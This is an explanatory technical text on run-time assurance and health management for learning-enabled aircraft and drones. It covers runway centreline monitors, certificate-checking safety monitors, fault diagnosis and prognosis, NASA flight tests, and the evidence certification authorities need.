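Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a monitor that relies mainly on other sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the task as steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped fund the work through its Assured Autonomy programme. According to the programme's website, the demonstration used a Boeing taxiing platform, and Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota took part.

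A network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, and this estimate guides the steering. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) gives an idea of the scale of such networks. The taxiing network it describes has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error to a conventional controller. (He and Schumann combine a similar NASA tracker with run-time monitoring.)

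The Collins system had to keep the aircraft on the pavement and also avoid unnecessary stops, since a stationary aircraft blocks the runway. Four monitors shared the work:

- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocity over time to estimate the distance from the centreline. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can correct the GPS estimate.
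- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it only when GPS and computer vision are both unavailable.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data.

A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues one of three commands (normal, slow or halt) based on the aircraft's present position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' results to become more certain, so the aircraft can often avoid a full stop.

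The confidence monitor helps decide only whether the aircraft may resume after a command to slow or halt, so a false alarm prolongs an intervention instead of causing one. This limited role is sensible, given how poorly the unfamiliar-input monitor in the landing study distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code meets them. It also checked a model of the whole architecture to confirm that each component's guarantees match the next one's assumptions.

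To provoke failures, the team trained the network only on morning images in one case and had it steer at four in the afternoon. In another case, they trained it only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation gives neither the number of runs nor the frequency of unnecessary stops, so the result shows that the design can work but does not establish a failure rate.

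Both defects also favoured the design, because a change in the light confuses a camera network but does not affect GPS. Losing GPS is the harder case, and the presentation describes no such run. The computer-vision monitor also needs a clear view of the painted line, so glare or worn paint could make it fail at the same time as the network, and such shared failures strongly affect any estimate of the remaining risk. The inertial monitor does not need to see the line, but its position estimate drifts. A constant error of just 0.01 m/s² in measured sideways acceleration would put the position off by 4.5 m after half a minute and 18 m after a minute, which is most of the distance from the centreline to the edge of a runway 45 m wide.

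### Must the monitor be as complex as the network?

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this is possible with conventional monitors on cars, and falling snow illustrates why. A laser scanner receives reflections from snowflakes as well as from obstacles. A simple monitor could brake when more than a set share of the scanner's points lies within the stopping distance. A low threshold would make the car brake for snow on an empty road, but with a high one it might hit a motorcycle, which reflects only a few of the points. To distinguish snow from obstacles, the monitor must recognise snow, which makes it a perception system too. The problem is worse with cameras because recognition usually requires another neural network.

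#### Independent sensors

The taxiing work answers the objection for anything whose position is known in advance, such as a centreline, a runway or a geofence. The monitor then needs to measure only the aircraft's position, which it can do without interpreting an image. This approach does not work for a fuel truck parked on the taxiway, because no database contains it. The ADS-B check has a similar limit, because it confirms only aircraft that broadcast their position.

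An assessor may also ask why the aircraft needs the network if the other sensor is good enough to overrule it. One possible answer is that the other sensor can establish that the aircraft is on the pavement but is not precise enough to steer by. That answer does not fit the Collins system easily, since Cofer calls the GPS estimate high-performance. Another answer is that the network must keep working when GPS is lost, but then the monitor loses its best source just when the aircraft depends most on the network.

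#### Simpler properties

A monitor may be able to check whether a perception network's outputs keep the whole system safe without checking whether each output is correct. In *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu (2024) replaces the perception network in a mathematical model of the system with an abstraction, for example one that allows the worst possible outputs. A model checker, software that explores all the model's behaviours, then works out which outputs keep the system safe. A run-time monitor can check the real network's outputs against the resulting rules. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* applies the idea to a case study of aircraft taxiing and claims strong safety guarantees.

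Such a monitor can be small, and it never processes an image. But it cannot detect a steady offset from the outputs alone. To detect one, its rules must relate the outputs to something else, such as the movement that the steering commands should have produced from a known starting point. The guarantee then depends on the model of the aircraft, and could fail on a slippery surface or in a crosswind that the model doesn't cover. This dead reckoning also becomes less certain with time, as the inertial monitor does.

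#### Evidence that the untrusted function must supply

Jackson and colleagues propose that the untrusted controller do the recognition and prove its conclusion to the monitor. With each proposed action, the controller must submit a certificate containing selected sensor readings, which the sensor has signed electronically so that the controller cannot forge them. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is usually much easier than finding the evidence.

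In the snow example, the controller discards the points it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest to the monitor. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that no gap between them exceeds a set size. Each point is physical evidence that the laser beam reached that far without obstruction. If the points are dense enough, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be in the way. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and discards its points, this leaves a hole in the pattern and the certificate fails.

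Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. Despite the confetti, the monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. When they altered the controller to filter out the cables, the monitor rejected its certificate. They verified the monitor's code by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

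The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162. This ratio somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 generated certificates. But the controller contained no machine learning, and a learned one would be far harder to verify than one would expect from its line count.

The guarantee does not cover a tall pole narrower than the permitted spacing, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A bug in the controller can also produce a bad certificate on a clear road and stop the car unnecessarily, which matters more where stopping is dangerous.

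The method transfers less easily to cameras, because a pixel does not show that the space in front of it is empty. Jackson and colleagues built certificates for lane markings in camera images but had not verified the monitors that check them. For a landing, a network could give the monitor the four runway corners it has detected, and the monitor could check that the image contains edges between them and that their shape fits the runway's known dimensions. This would catch a runway falsely detected in a field, but not the selection of a parallel runway of the same size, so the monitor would still need an independent measurement of the aircraft's position.

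#### Systems that use foundation models

Some designers now want to use foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad data, to interpret scenes and plan actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that combines checks on simpler properties with evidence that the model must supply. The model has to translate sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, their positions and the relations between them, and may not control the vehicle directly. A monitor checks rules about that description. If a rule fails, the system blocks or changes the action, or transfers control to a verified safe controller, as in Simplex.

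Each entry in the description must include more than a label. An entry for a pedestrian should also give the evidence for the classification, its uncertainty, the time and place for which it is valid, and the conditions in which the model is expected to be reliable. The model must be able to report "unknown", and the monitor can restrict the vehicle as uncertainty grows, before any limit is broken. Engineers would set the uncertainty limits by testing near known failures. Zheng and colleagues call such limits empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. They would also let foundation models draft monitoring rules if an independent tool checks every draft.

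This is an untested research agenda, and it only partly solves the original problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the model omits a pedestrian, the later reasoning may be flawless but apply to the wrong scene. They want interfaces that carry evidence and uncertainty with each fact, but a missing pedestrian has no entry to attach uncertainty to. To catch the omission, the monitor needs evidence that the space ahead is empty. A laser scanner can supply this at short range, but a list of recognised objects cannot.

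## Adjusting the envelope to the vehicle's health

Even a monitor with exact position data will act too late if the vehicle can no longer recover as sharply as the applicant assumed. The drone's 73 m trigger threshold is based on a healthy drone with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s². In the worst case behind that figure, the drone starts to brake 57.8 m from the boundary at 21.5 m/s. If a weak motor cuts braking to 2.5 m/s² and the threshold stays the same, the drone crosses the boundary at about 13 m/s, even though the monitor has followed its rule correctly.

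The applicant can move the threshold or lower the speed limit. The same formula gives both options:

| Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Threshold at 20 m/s (m) | Highest speed for which 73 m is enough (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 81 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 92 | 17.3 |
| 2.5 | 108 | 15.8 |

Each further loss of braking adds more stopping distance than the one before. Lowering the speed limit suits a drone that works in a confined area, but an assured function must then enforce the limit.

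An ageing battery delivers less power, which can weaken the braking, and shortens the time available for a recovery. With 200 seconds of flight left and a ground speed of 15 m/s, the drone cannot reach a landing site more than 3 km away, so returning to a base beyond that range no longer counts as a recovery function and coverage shrinks. A drifting position sensor does not affect the drone's performance, but it makes the 5 m allowance for position error too small. If the error could grow by another 10 m, the threshold has to rise to 83 m.

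### From a symptom to a new threshold

Detection, diagnosis, prognosis and response each give the safety monitor more specific information than the step before.

Suppose the drone's computer compares commanded with measured deceleration every time the drone slows down, and finds a shortfall. At this stage the monitor receives only a warning, not a new braking value. It can switch to a cautious threshold that engineers set in advance, such as 108 m, or wait for more information. Noise makes such warnings unreliable. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* describes the usual remedy on spacecraft, which is to react only if a reading stays beyond its limit for a set time, although this delays the response. It also reports that Kepler, NASA's space telescope, entered its protective safe mode several times because of false alarms from sensor noise.

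Diagnosis looks for the cause of the shortfall, which could be a weak motor or an accelerometer that reads low. Srivastava and Schumann (2013), in *Software health management*, consider it critical to distinguish a sensor fault from a fault in the system itself. They warn that extra sensors are not always enough to tell the two apart, in which case the computer also needs a model of how the system behaves. They want the diagnosis to produce a ranked list of causes with a confidence for each. The monitor cannot use the name of a fault directly, so engineers must translate each cause into the quantities the threshold depends on. For example, the faulty accelerometer leaves braking at 4 m/s², while the weak motor might reduce it to 3 m/s².

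Prognosis predicts how long that value will hold. If braking is now 3 m/s² and falling by 0.1 m/s² per minute, and the drone needs five minutes to get home, the monitor should use 2.5 m/s² for the whole flight back, which raises the threshold from 92 m to 108 m. Such a forecast is hard to justify. *Criticality of Prognostics in the Operations of Autonomous Aircraft* points out that suitable data, especially from faulty components, are not always available, and that designers must also quantify the uncertainty. The monitor therefore has to use the pessimistic end of the forecast.

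The response may be a new threshold, a lower speed limit, notice that a recovery function is unavailable, or an immediate landing. ASTM requires designers to determine the limits during design, so in flight, health management may select only from the existing rows of the table above. Some faults need no response, which Bajwa accepts for failures that are very unlikely or have very minor effects. The stronger responses Bajwa describes range from notifying an operator, to entering safe mode, to sending new software from the ground.

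### Diagnosing the software itself

Srivastava and Schumann also propose health management for software, to supplement verification when a program meets conditions its designers did not foresee. "Software sensors" track processor load, memory use, the length of message queues and errors such as division by zero. Some software failures develop slowly enough to predict. The Mars rover Spirit filled its onboard file system within 18 days and then restarted repeatedly. They think a health monitor could have predicted the failure from the shrinking free space.

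Temporal-logic monitors, like those for right-of-way rules, can detect that a program is misbehaving. To find the cause, engineers can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and symptoms with a probability attached to each link. Suppose position updates stop arriving because either the sensor has failed, with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or a full memory has blocked the program, with a prior of 1 in 10,000. The message queue is also unusually long, which happens in 1% of sensor failures and 90% of memory failures. The relative weights are then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 for a sensor failure and 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 for a memory failure. The long queue therefore makes a memory failure nine times more likely than a sensor failure, even though its prior probability was ten times lower.

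NASA's R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) combines both techniques. It filters incoming signals, checks them against temporal-logic rules, and can pass the results to a Bayesian network. Schumann, Roychoudhury and Kulkarni added prognosis to R2U2 so that predictions of failure could improve the diagnosis and allow earlier decisions.

### R2U2 and SYSAI on the runway

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies R2U2 to a neural-network centreline tracker like the one in the Collins demonstration. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10° persists for more than ten seconds. The numerical limits for such rules come from a second tool, SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI). SYSAI runs the system in a flight simulator, builds a statistical model of the outcomes, and selects further runs near the boundary between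 success and failure, where each run adds the most information. Selecting runs this way saves a lot of time because each one takes about three minutes.

A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Runs that started left of the centreline went better than those that started right of it, which suggested a gap in the training data or a problem with the camera position or the controller. An applicant could not choose the limit by success rate alone, because on a runway 100 feet wide, an aircraft 50 feet from the centreline has reached the edge.

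With the 40-foot limit, the system performed satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. He and Schumann's follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, turned this finding into one of 28 rules for R2U2. The rule permits operation from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., although the paper puts the afternoon drop in performance at 2 p.m. An assessor would have to ask why the rule allows the extra half hour.

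Dirt on the camera lens is the clearest example of health management in this work. SYSAI placed a black square at different points in the image and mapped where it disrupted the steering. The square did no harm in most places, but it could make the system fail near the horizon or close to the front wheel. The monitor finds the blocked area with conventional code, compares it with the map, and raises an alarm only if the dirt is in a risky place and stays there. A monitor that reacted to any dirt of a given size would cause many unnecessary interventions.

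In the follow-up, the switch can choose between two networks before it resorts to the assured fallback. The first performs better overall but is sensitive to dirt in certain places. When dirt appears there, the switch selects the second, which is less accurate but tolerates dirt better. Another rule limits how often the system may switch back and forth. He and Schumann argue that R2U2 gives assurance that the selected network performs safely, although the network itself is unassured. That assurance is only as good as a statistical map made with black squares in a simulator, and real dirt, such as a smeared insect, may affect the image differently. The second network is easier to defend as a way to avoid needless stops, while the safety argument still depends on the fallback.

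He and colleagues did not use R2U2's Bayesian network or prognosis in their case study, and the follow-up leaves prognosis to future work. Neither paper reports how often the monitor missed a fault or raised a false alarm.

### Replacing the crew's fault handling

On a piloted aircraft, the crew does much of the diagnosis and response. After an engine exploded on a Qantas Airbus A380, the pilots had to sort through hundreds of diagnostic messages, some of them contradictory. Srivastava and Schumann mention one message that recommended pumping fuel across the aircraft to balance it, although the pumps no longer worked. The pilots had several hours to work through the messages because the aircraft was flying stably. An unmanned aircraft needs software to do this work, particularly if it has lost its link to the ground.

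The British ASTRAEA programme tried to develop such software as part of a £32 million effort to let unmanned aircraft share civil airspace. *ASTRAEA T7* (Downes, 2007) describes its health-management project, which was meant to let an aircraft monitor its own state, predict its present and future capabilities, and decide how to respond. *Autonomous Prognostics and Health Management (APHM)*, by Stecki, Cross and colleagues, presents a design for engines. Before flight, engineers model how each failure spreads through the engine and choose sensors that can tell the failures apart. In flight, the software matches unusual readings to a failure, estimates the remaining life, and proposes actions to a human or a higher-level program that takes into account how important the mission is.

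In one example, a twin-engine aircraft is on a search and rescue mission with one engine already shut down. The other is running at 80% thrust to compensate when its oil pressure drops. Unlike a simple warning light, the software traces the drop to a worn bearing in the oil pump and estimates that the engine could run for two hours at 60% thrust or four hours at 30%. The mission needs the equivalent of both engines at 30% for two hours, so one engine alone must supply at least 60%. The software also gives the operator four options: restart the damaged engine and run both at 30%, continue on one engine at no less than 60%, change or abandon the mission, or reduce thrust to 70% and see whether the oil pressure recovers.

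Stecki and colleagues described a plan for this demonstrator, based on a Rolls-Royce 250 engine with more than 12,000 modelled connections, but had no results yet. ASTRAEA first demonstrated much of its technology in simulation. Shephard Media's *Landmark Demonstration of Unmanned Flight* describes two simulated missions under a human commander and a pilot. The programme then flew a Jetstream airliner as a stand-in for an unmanned aircraft, with pilots aboard who could hand control to the experimental system. FlightGlobal reported that about a dozen flights had taken place and about 25 more were planned, to test automatic avoidance of other aircraft and bad weather, as well as emergency landings. According to *BAE Systems*, a project summary from the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute, the second phase ended with a flight from Warton to Inverness in April 2013 under a safety pilot. The summary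 lists prognostics and health management among the technologies that the third phase, which began in 2014, aimed to add. The Jetstream flights are therefore evidence for automatic flight and avoidance, but provide little evidence about fault handling.

### NASA's in-flight risk assessment

NASA flew a system that connects component health to a decision. Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, built it for a drone with eight motors. About once a second, a Bayesian network combines the condition of the autopilot, motors and battery with the wind speed to estimate the likelihood of losing control. A second model predicts where the drone would crash and estimates the probability of a casualty there, allowing for people sheltered by buildings. A table then determines the response:

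| Likelihood of losing control | Casualty probability below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Land now | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Continue | Land at assigned site | Land at assigned site | Land now |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Continue | Land at assigned site | Land at assigned site | Land at assigned site |
| Below 0.01 | Continue | Continue | Continue | Refer to operator or continue |

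Other monitors detect obstacles, lost radio links, poor satellite navigation and geofence violations. If several trigger at once, landing immediately takes priority over flying to an assigned site, which takes priority over hovering. The team tested 92 combinations of network inputs on the ground. The first round exposed a design error, and after the team corrected it, all the cases passed.

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports 61 flights from August 2021 to July 2022 in which the system only recorded what it would have done. In another 54, up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot. On one of these, the drone hovered twice near buildings, turned towards its assigned landing site when it approached a dense crowd, and later began an immediate descent. The pilot took over after each intervention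 and resumed the route.

The buildings and crowds existed only in the software. NASA did not damage the motors or the autopilot because it wanted to avoid losing the drone. The team instead entered a constant wind of 8 m/s, which kept the estimated likelihood of losing control at 0.1 or more, so that the response depended mostly on the simulated people on the ground. In the two flights the report describes in detail, the only component-health alert was a low battery. The system recommended an immediate landing. After the ground station confirmed the low charge, the pilot took control and flew the drone back. An earlier test had shown that the estimate of remaining battery life was noisy and needed calibration.

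The flights are good evidence that the software chose the intended action and that the autopilot accepted it. They provide much less evidence about diagnosis, and none about adjusting a threshold to the drone's health, because the drone's obstacle distance limit stayed at 50 feet. The recoveries also relied on the unassured autopilot's landing and hovering modes. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could not control the drone.

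### When a fault outruns the diagnosis

A sudden fault causes the same difficulty as a sudden rise in wind. If the drone is 75 m from its boundary at 20 m/s when its guaranteed braking drops to 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop. Even if it diagnosed the fault instantly and braked fully at once, it would cross the boundary at 5 m/s. Diagnosis takes time, and a rule that waits ten seconds, as R2U2's heading rule does, would let this drone fly 200 m before responding.

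If the drone must survive a sudden loss of that size, its threshold has to be 108 m from the moment it takes off, even if nothing has gone wrong. The designer can instead make the loss smaller, for example by adding spare motors. On NASA's drone, the failure of one of the eight motors counts as a warning that requires no action.

Gradual faults leave time to adjust the envelope. If braking falls from 4 to 2.5 m/s² over ten minutes, it weakens by 0.0025 m/s² each second. If diagnosis and a complete recovery are allowed 30 seconds, the drone's braking could be 0.075 m/s² weaker than the value the monitor uses, which adds at most about 3 m to the threshold. If the same decline takes one minute, the added distance rises to as much as 21 m, which removes most of the benefit of health management.

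The applicant therefore needs evidence about how fast each fault develops. Stecki and colleagues contrast a fan blade that breaks when debris strikes it, which requires immediate action, with a compressor blade that is damaged by a bird and later cracks through fatigue. Reducing the engine speed slows the crack's growth, so an early response also gives more time for a better diagnosis.

### The worst plausible diagnosis or the likeliest

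Different faults can produce the same readings. Stecki and colleagues would choose the most likely fault in such cases, but they also advise designers to add sensors that remove the ambiguity or to prepare responses that allow for it. For motors, Ancel and colleagues instead use the most severe of the individual readings as the overall status.

The drone example shows the drawback of each choice. Suppose a braking shortfall appears once in 1,000 flight hours. In 90% of cases the accelerometer is wrong and braking is still 4 m/s², and in 10% a weak motor has reduced it to 2.5 m/s². The drone flies for another hour after each warning and needs a recovery about once in 100 hours. If the monitor acts on the likeliest diagnosis, it keeps the 73 m threshold, and the drone will need a recovery with too short a threshold about once in a million hours (1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100). If the monitor acts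 on the worst diagnosis, it can keep the 73 m threshold by slowing the drone to 15.8 m/s. About once in 1,000 hours, the remaining hour's journey will then take about a quarter longer.

For a threshold or a speed limit, the worst plausible diagnosis is usually the better choice, but it is hard to decide what is plausible. If crossing the boundary would be catastrophic and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same calculation allows the applicant to ignore the weak motor only if its probability is below 1 in 10,000. A Bayesian network can produce a probability that small, but the applicant has to justify it. In NASA's system, specialists used their judgement to estimate the probabilities for loss of control, which could hardly justify such a fine distinction.

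Acting on the worst possible diagnosis is unwise when the response is itself dangerous. Low oil pressure in the only running engine might mean that it is about to fail, but shutting it down makes the loss of power certain. NASA's table has a similar weakness, because at the highest likelihood of losing control it requires an immediate landing even above a dense crowd. A controlled descent is gentler than a crash, but the table includes no check that the ground below is clear. Excessive caution has also occurred on airliners. Stecki and colleagues cite an operator's complaint that automatic fault detection could shut down a healthy system.

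For actions like these, the designer should compare their outcomes under every plausible diagnosis. Reducing the engine to 70% thrust and watching the oil pressure does little harm if the sensor is wrong and helps if the bearing is worn. The drone can similarly slow down at once and then brake briefly, well away from the boundary, while it compares the accelerometer with satellite measurements of its speed. If both show weak braking, the monitor keeps the lower limit. If the satellite measurements show normal braking over several tests, the monitor can restore the old limit, provided the assessor has approved the rule for doing so.

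## Showing that the health-management function can be trusted

When health management only advises maintenance staff, people can check its findings before acting on them. A missed fault may still be found at the next scheduled inspection, and a false warning usually leads only to an unnecessary inspection. Nobody has time to check the findings when health management sets the monitor's trigger threshold in flight. A missed fault can then leave the drone with a threshold of 73 m when it needs 108 m, and a false warning can make it land in the wrong place.

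*Vehicle-Level Reasoning Systems* (Srivastava, Mylaraswamy and colleagues, 2011) says that the more severe the hazards a health function could cause, the more closely assessors must examine it. The paper reserves the closest examination for functions that move an aircraft's control surfaces to test for a fault, such as ice on the wings. The short braking test suggested for the drone belongs in this group.

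EASA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015) extends the airliner rule against catastrophic single failures to remotely piloted aircraft. If the health-management function misses a motor fault, this harms the drone only if the drone also needs a recovery. A false command to land can do harm without a second failure, so the applicant must show that it cannot cause a catastrophe by itself.

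### Maintenance credit

Authorities have so far approved health functions mainly for maintenance. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, gives the example of an engine whose bearings shed metal particles as they wear. Mechanics inspect magnetic plugs in the oil system for these particles every 100 flight hours. If the manufacturer adds a sensor that measures the debris continuously, it may be able to extend the interval to 500 hours. This reduction in inspections is a maintenance credit. If the engine has the sensor from the start, there is no earlier schedule to compare with, and Rajamani calls the benefit an airworthiness credit.

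Helicopters were an early case, because their health and usage monitoring systems track vibration in the transmission. The FAA's guidance for them treats the sensors, the data link and the ground computers as one function. It permits off-the-shelf ground equipment with safeguards such as dissimilar hardware or independently developed software. Buderath and Adhikari, in *Simulation Framework and Certification Guidance for Condition Monitoring and Prognostic Health Management*, described the approval process as it stood in 2012:

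1. The applicant classifies how severe the consequences of a wrong result could be and shows that the airborne and ground equipment have matching integrity.
2. The applicant shows that it understands how the monitored part fails, then tests the method against criteria in a plan that the authority has approved.
3. The system enters service as an adviser only, while engineers use the data to calibrate sensors and tune the algorithms.
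4. The operator begins to rely on the system, with instructions for training, maintenance and continued checks.

Using the function in an advisory role is a sensible way to collect evidence, but tuning it afterwards changes the algorithm that the applicant validated. An assessor should therefore ask which version produced the test results. The highest severity level in this process is also only hazardous, whereas a function that sets a trigger threshold may have catastrophic failures.

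The process was little used. Buderath and Adhikari cite a 2007 paper in which Larder and colleagues found that helicopter systems had earned very few credits and that the guidance was largely untested.

### Recent guidance

In his 2025 review, Rajamani identifies three developments that should make approval easier. The first is a new step in MSG-3, the industry's method for planning airliner maintenance. Planners already rank each failure by severity and assign scheduled tasks to prevent it. The new step lets them decide whether health monitoring may replace a task or allow it to be done less often.

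Rajamani also cites the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), a circular that gives operators voluntary guidance on their maintenance programmes and leaves design standards to the agency's certification service. This is narrower than his description of it as setting requirements for health functions on any aircraft certified in the United States. The circular allows an operator to judge an aircraft system fit for flight from health data alone if the health function has design approval for that use. If data are missing, a mechanic may have to do the ordinary inspection instead.

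The third development is a nine-question checklist in *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), published by the standards body SAE International. It extends earlier guidance for engines to the whole vehicle, and under it integrity should match the possible consequences of failure. Rajamani, who is active in SAE's standards work, calls it a roadmap. Applicants must still follow DO-178C for onboard software and the usual safety assessment guides.

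Manufacturers and airlines therefore have a clearer route to replacing inspections, but these developments do not settle how to approve a diagnosis that changes an aircraft's limits in flight. A closer precedent is the approval of twin-engine airliners for long routes far from a diversion airport. SAE's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* notes that operators have used ground-based health management to comply with those rules. The health data help support permission to fly these routes, but the analysis takes place on the ground and does not command the aircraft.

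### The ASCOS case study

*ASCOS certification case study* (Delaigue, Heckmann and colleagues, 2015), from a European research project on certification, describes a health function with much more authority. The hypothetical aircraft is a remotely piloted cargo plane about the size of an Airbus A320. Its autonomous failure-management system would detect and isolate faults, reconfigure the aircraft and, if necessary, divert to an emergency landing site. In autonomous mode the remote pilot would be a backup.

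The argument starts from the claim that the system contributes to acceptably safe operation, which the team defined as no worse than equivalent flights with a pilot aboard. Five supporting claims follow the system through its life:

1. The specification is safe.
2. The logical design meets the specification and is realistic.
3. The implementation is complete and correct.
4. The transition into service is safe.
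5. Monitoring in service continues to show that the system is safe.

The team developed only the first two in detail. Roelen, van der Geest and colleagues (2015), in *WP4 Final Report*, list 18 hazards with their severities, including these four:

| Situation | Severity |
|---|---|
| Control link lost, failure management working | Major |
| Failure management lost, remote pilot takes over | Major |
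| Control link and air traffic communications lost, failure management working | Hazardous |
| Neither failure management nor the remote pilot can control the aircraft | Catastrophic |

The last row shows how reliable failure management must be when the system is operating without its control link. If the link fails once in 1,000 flight hours, keeping the catastrophic case at 10⁻⁹ per hour means that failure management can be unavailable or wrong in no more than one in a million of those failures.

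The case study has a gap in how it handles unexpected events. Delaigue and colleagues state that such an event "cannot be automatically managed" because nobody can anticipate it. If an onboard system detects its effects, the aircraft may be able to reconfigure itself. Otherwise they leave the event to the remote pilot, who cannot help if the link has failed. Pilots aboard also notice some faults only by feel, such as when the aircraft responds unusually to the controls, so an aircraft with no pilot aboard would need extra sensors and cameras to detect them.

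Delaigue and colleagues also found that the main guide to aircraft development did not cover the interface with air traffic control, and that nobody had developed an equivalent of assurance levels for tasks that people perform. The argument contained only a placeholder for assumptions about the rest of the aircraft. Roelen and colleagues add that such an argument is laborious to build and that the guidance was insufficient. They expected such arguments to help under rules that set safety goals, but to bring "little to no benefits" under rules that prescribe how to comply.

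The study therefore supplies a structure for a safety case, but no evidence that any diagnostic method works.

### The evidence an assessor needs

In another ASCOS case study, on a system that recovers an airliner after loss of control, Roelen and colleagues separate failures that the crew knows about, failures that go unnoticed, and wrong actions by the system. They rate the severity as hazardous if the crew loses control knowing that the system is unavailable, and as catastrophic if the system unexpectedly fails to respond or drives a control surface to its limit. A health-management function likewise needs separate evidence about unavailability, missed faults and false alarms.

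*Fault coverage* is the share of dangerous faults that the function can detect. (This differs from ASTM's coverage, which concerns operating conditions.) Suppose faults that weaken the drone's braking occur once in 10,000 flight hours, and mechanics check the motors every ten hours. A fault that the health function misses then lasts five hours on average. If the drone needs a recovery once in 100 hours, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that it will need one during that time. Let m be the share of faults missed. The rate of recoveries with too short a threshold is

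1/10,000 × m × 1/20 = 5m × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

If every such recovery ends in catastrophe, a target of 10⁻⁹ allows the function to miss at most one fault in 5,000.

Tests have to measure detection delay and false detections together, because reducing one often increases the other. Suppose the drone checks its motors once a second and noise pushes the reading past its limit in one check out of 100. Acting on every one of these readings would cause 36 false warnings an hour. Waiting for three in a row reduces this to about one in 280 hours, provided the noise in successive readings is independent. Vibration that lasts several seconds would break that assumption. The two extra seconds hardly matter if a motor weakens over ten minutes, but they could matter if it fails suddenly, because a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 40 m in two seconds.

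Even a rate of one false warning every 280 hours means about 36 false warnings for every real fault. An applicant who reports only the share of faults detected leaves out this ratio. The assessor also needs the longest credible detection delay, because the few slow detections that cause accidents can be hidden in an average.

The applicant has to show that predictions of remaining life are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match what happens. If the function gives a motor a 95% chance of lasting another 30 minutes, about 95 in 100 motors with that forecast should last that long. Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be badly calibrated at the pessimistic end of the predicted range, which the monitor uses.

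Unforeseen and combined faults need separate tests. Twenty types of fault can form 190 pairs, and a function that identifies each fault correctly on its own may misdiagnose two that occur together. Srivastava and colleagues describe a spreading fault in which corrupted navigation data cause an autopilot to overcompensate with engine thrust. The engine overheats, and problems follow in the generators and power supply. A function that monitored only the engine would wrongly diagnose an engine fault. Since nobody can test every combination, the applicant should also show that readings which fit no known fault lead to an "unknown" verdict and a safe response.

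### Why rare faults leave few data

The drone's health function may miss one fault in 5,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the applicant needs n faults without a single miss, where

(1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 15,000.

At one fault in 10,000 hours, that takes 150 million flight hours, or 150 years for a fleet that flies a million hours a year. After its first year the fleet would have had about 100 faults, and even if the function caught them all, the applicant could claim only that it misses fewer than about 3% of faults.

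Engineers can test a health-management function by damaging motors on a rig or injecting faults into a simulation, but 15,000 simulated copies of one fault show little about how it would handle a motor that fails in another way. Buderath and Adhikari similarly point out that cracks in aircraft structures are so rare that collecting evidence in flight might take years. A few flights can show that crack-detection equipment is fit to fly, but not that it finds cracks, so the applicant has to justify extrapolating from laboratory specimens to the aircraft.

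Good maintenance also removes evidence of how long parts would have lasted. The FAA gives the example of an operator that replaces brakes with 5% of their wear remaining, although the approved alert level is 2%. Workshop findings are more useful for checking diagnoses, and the FAA asks some operators to report both missed faults and warnings that the workshop could not confirm. Even where records exist, Srivastava and colleagues say that privacy, commercial and legal concerns often make it impossible to obtain well-documented ones.

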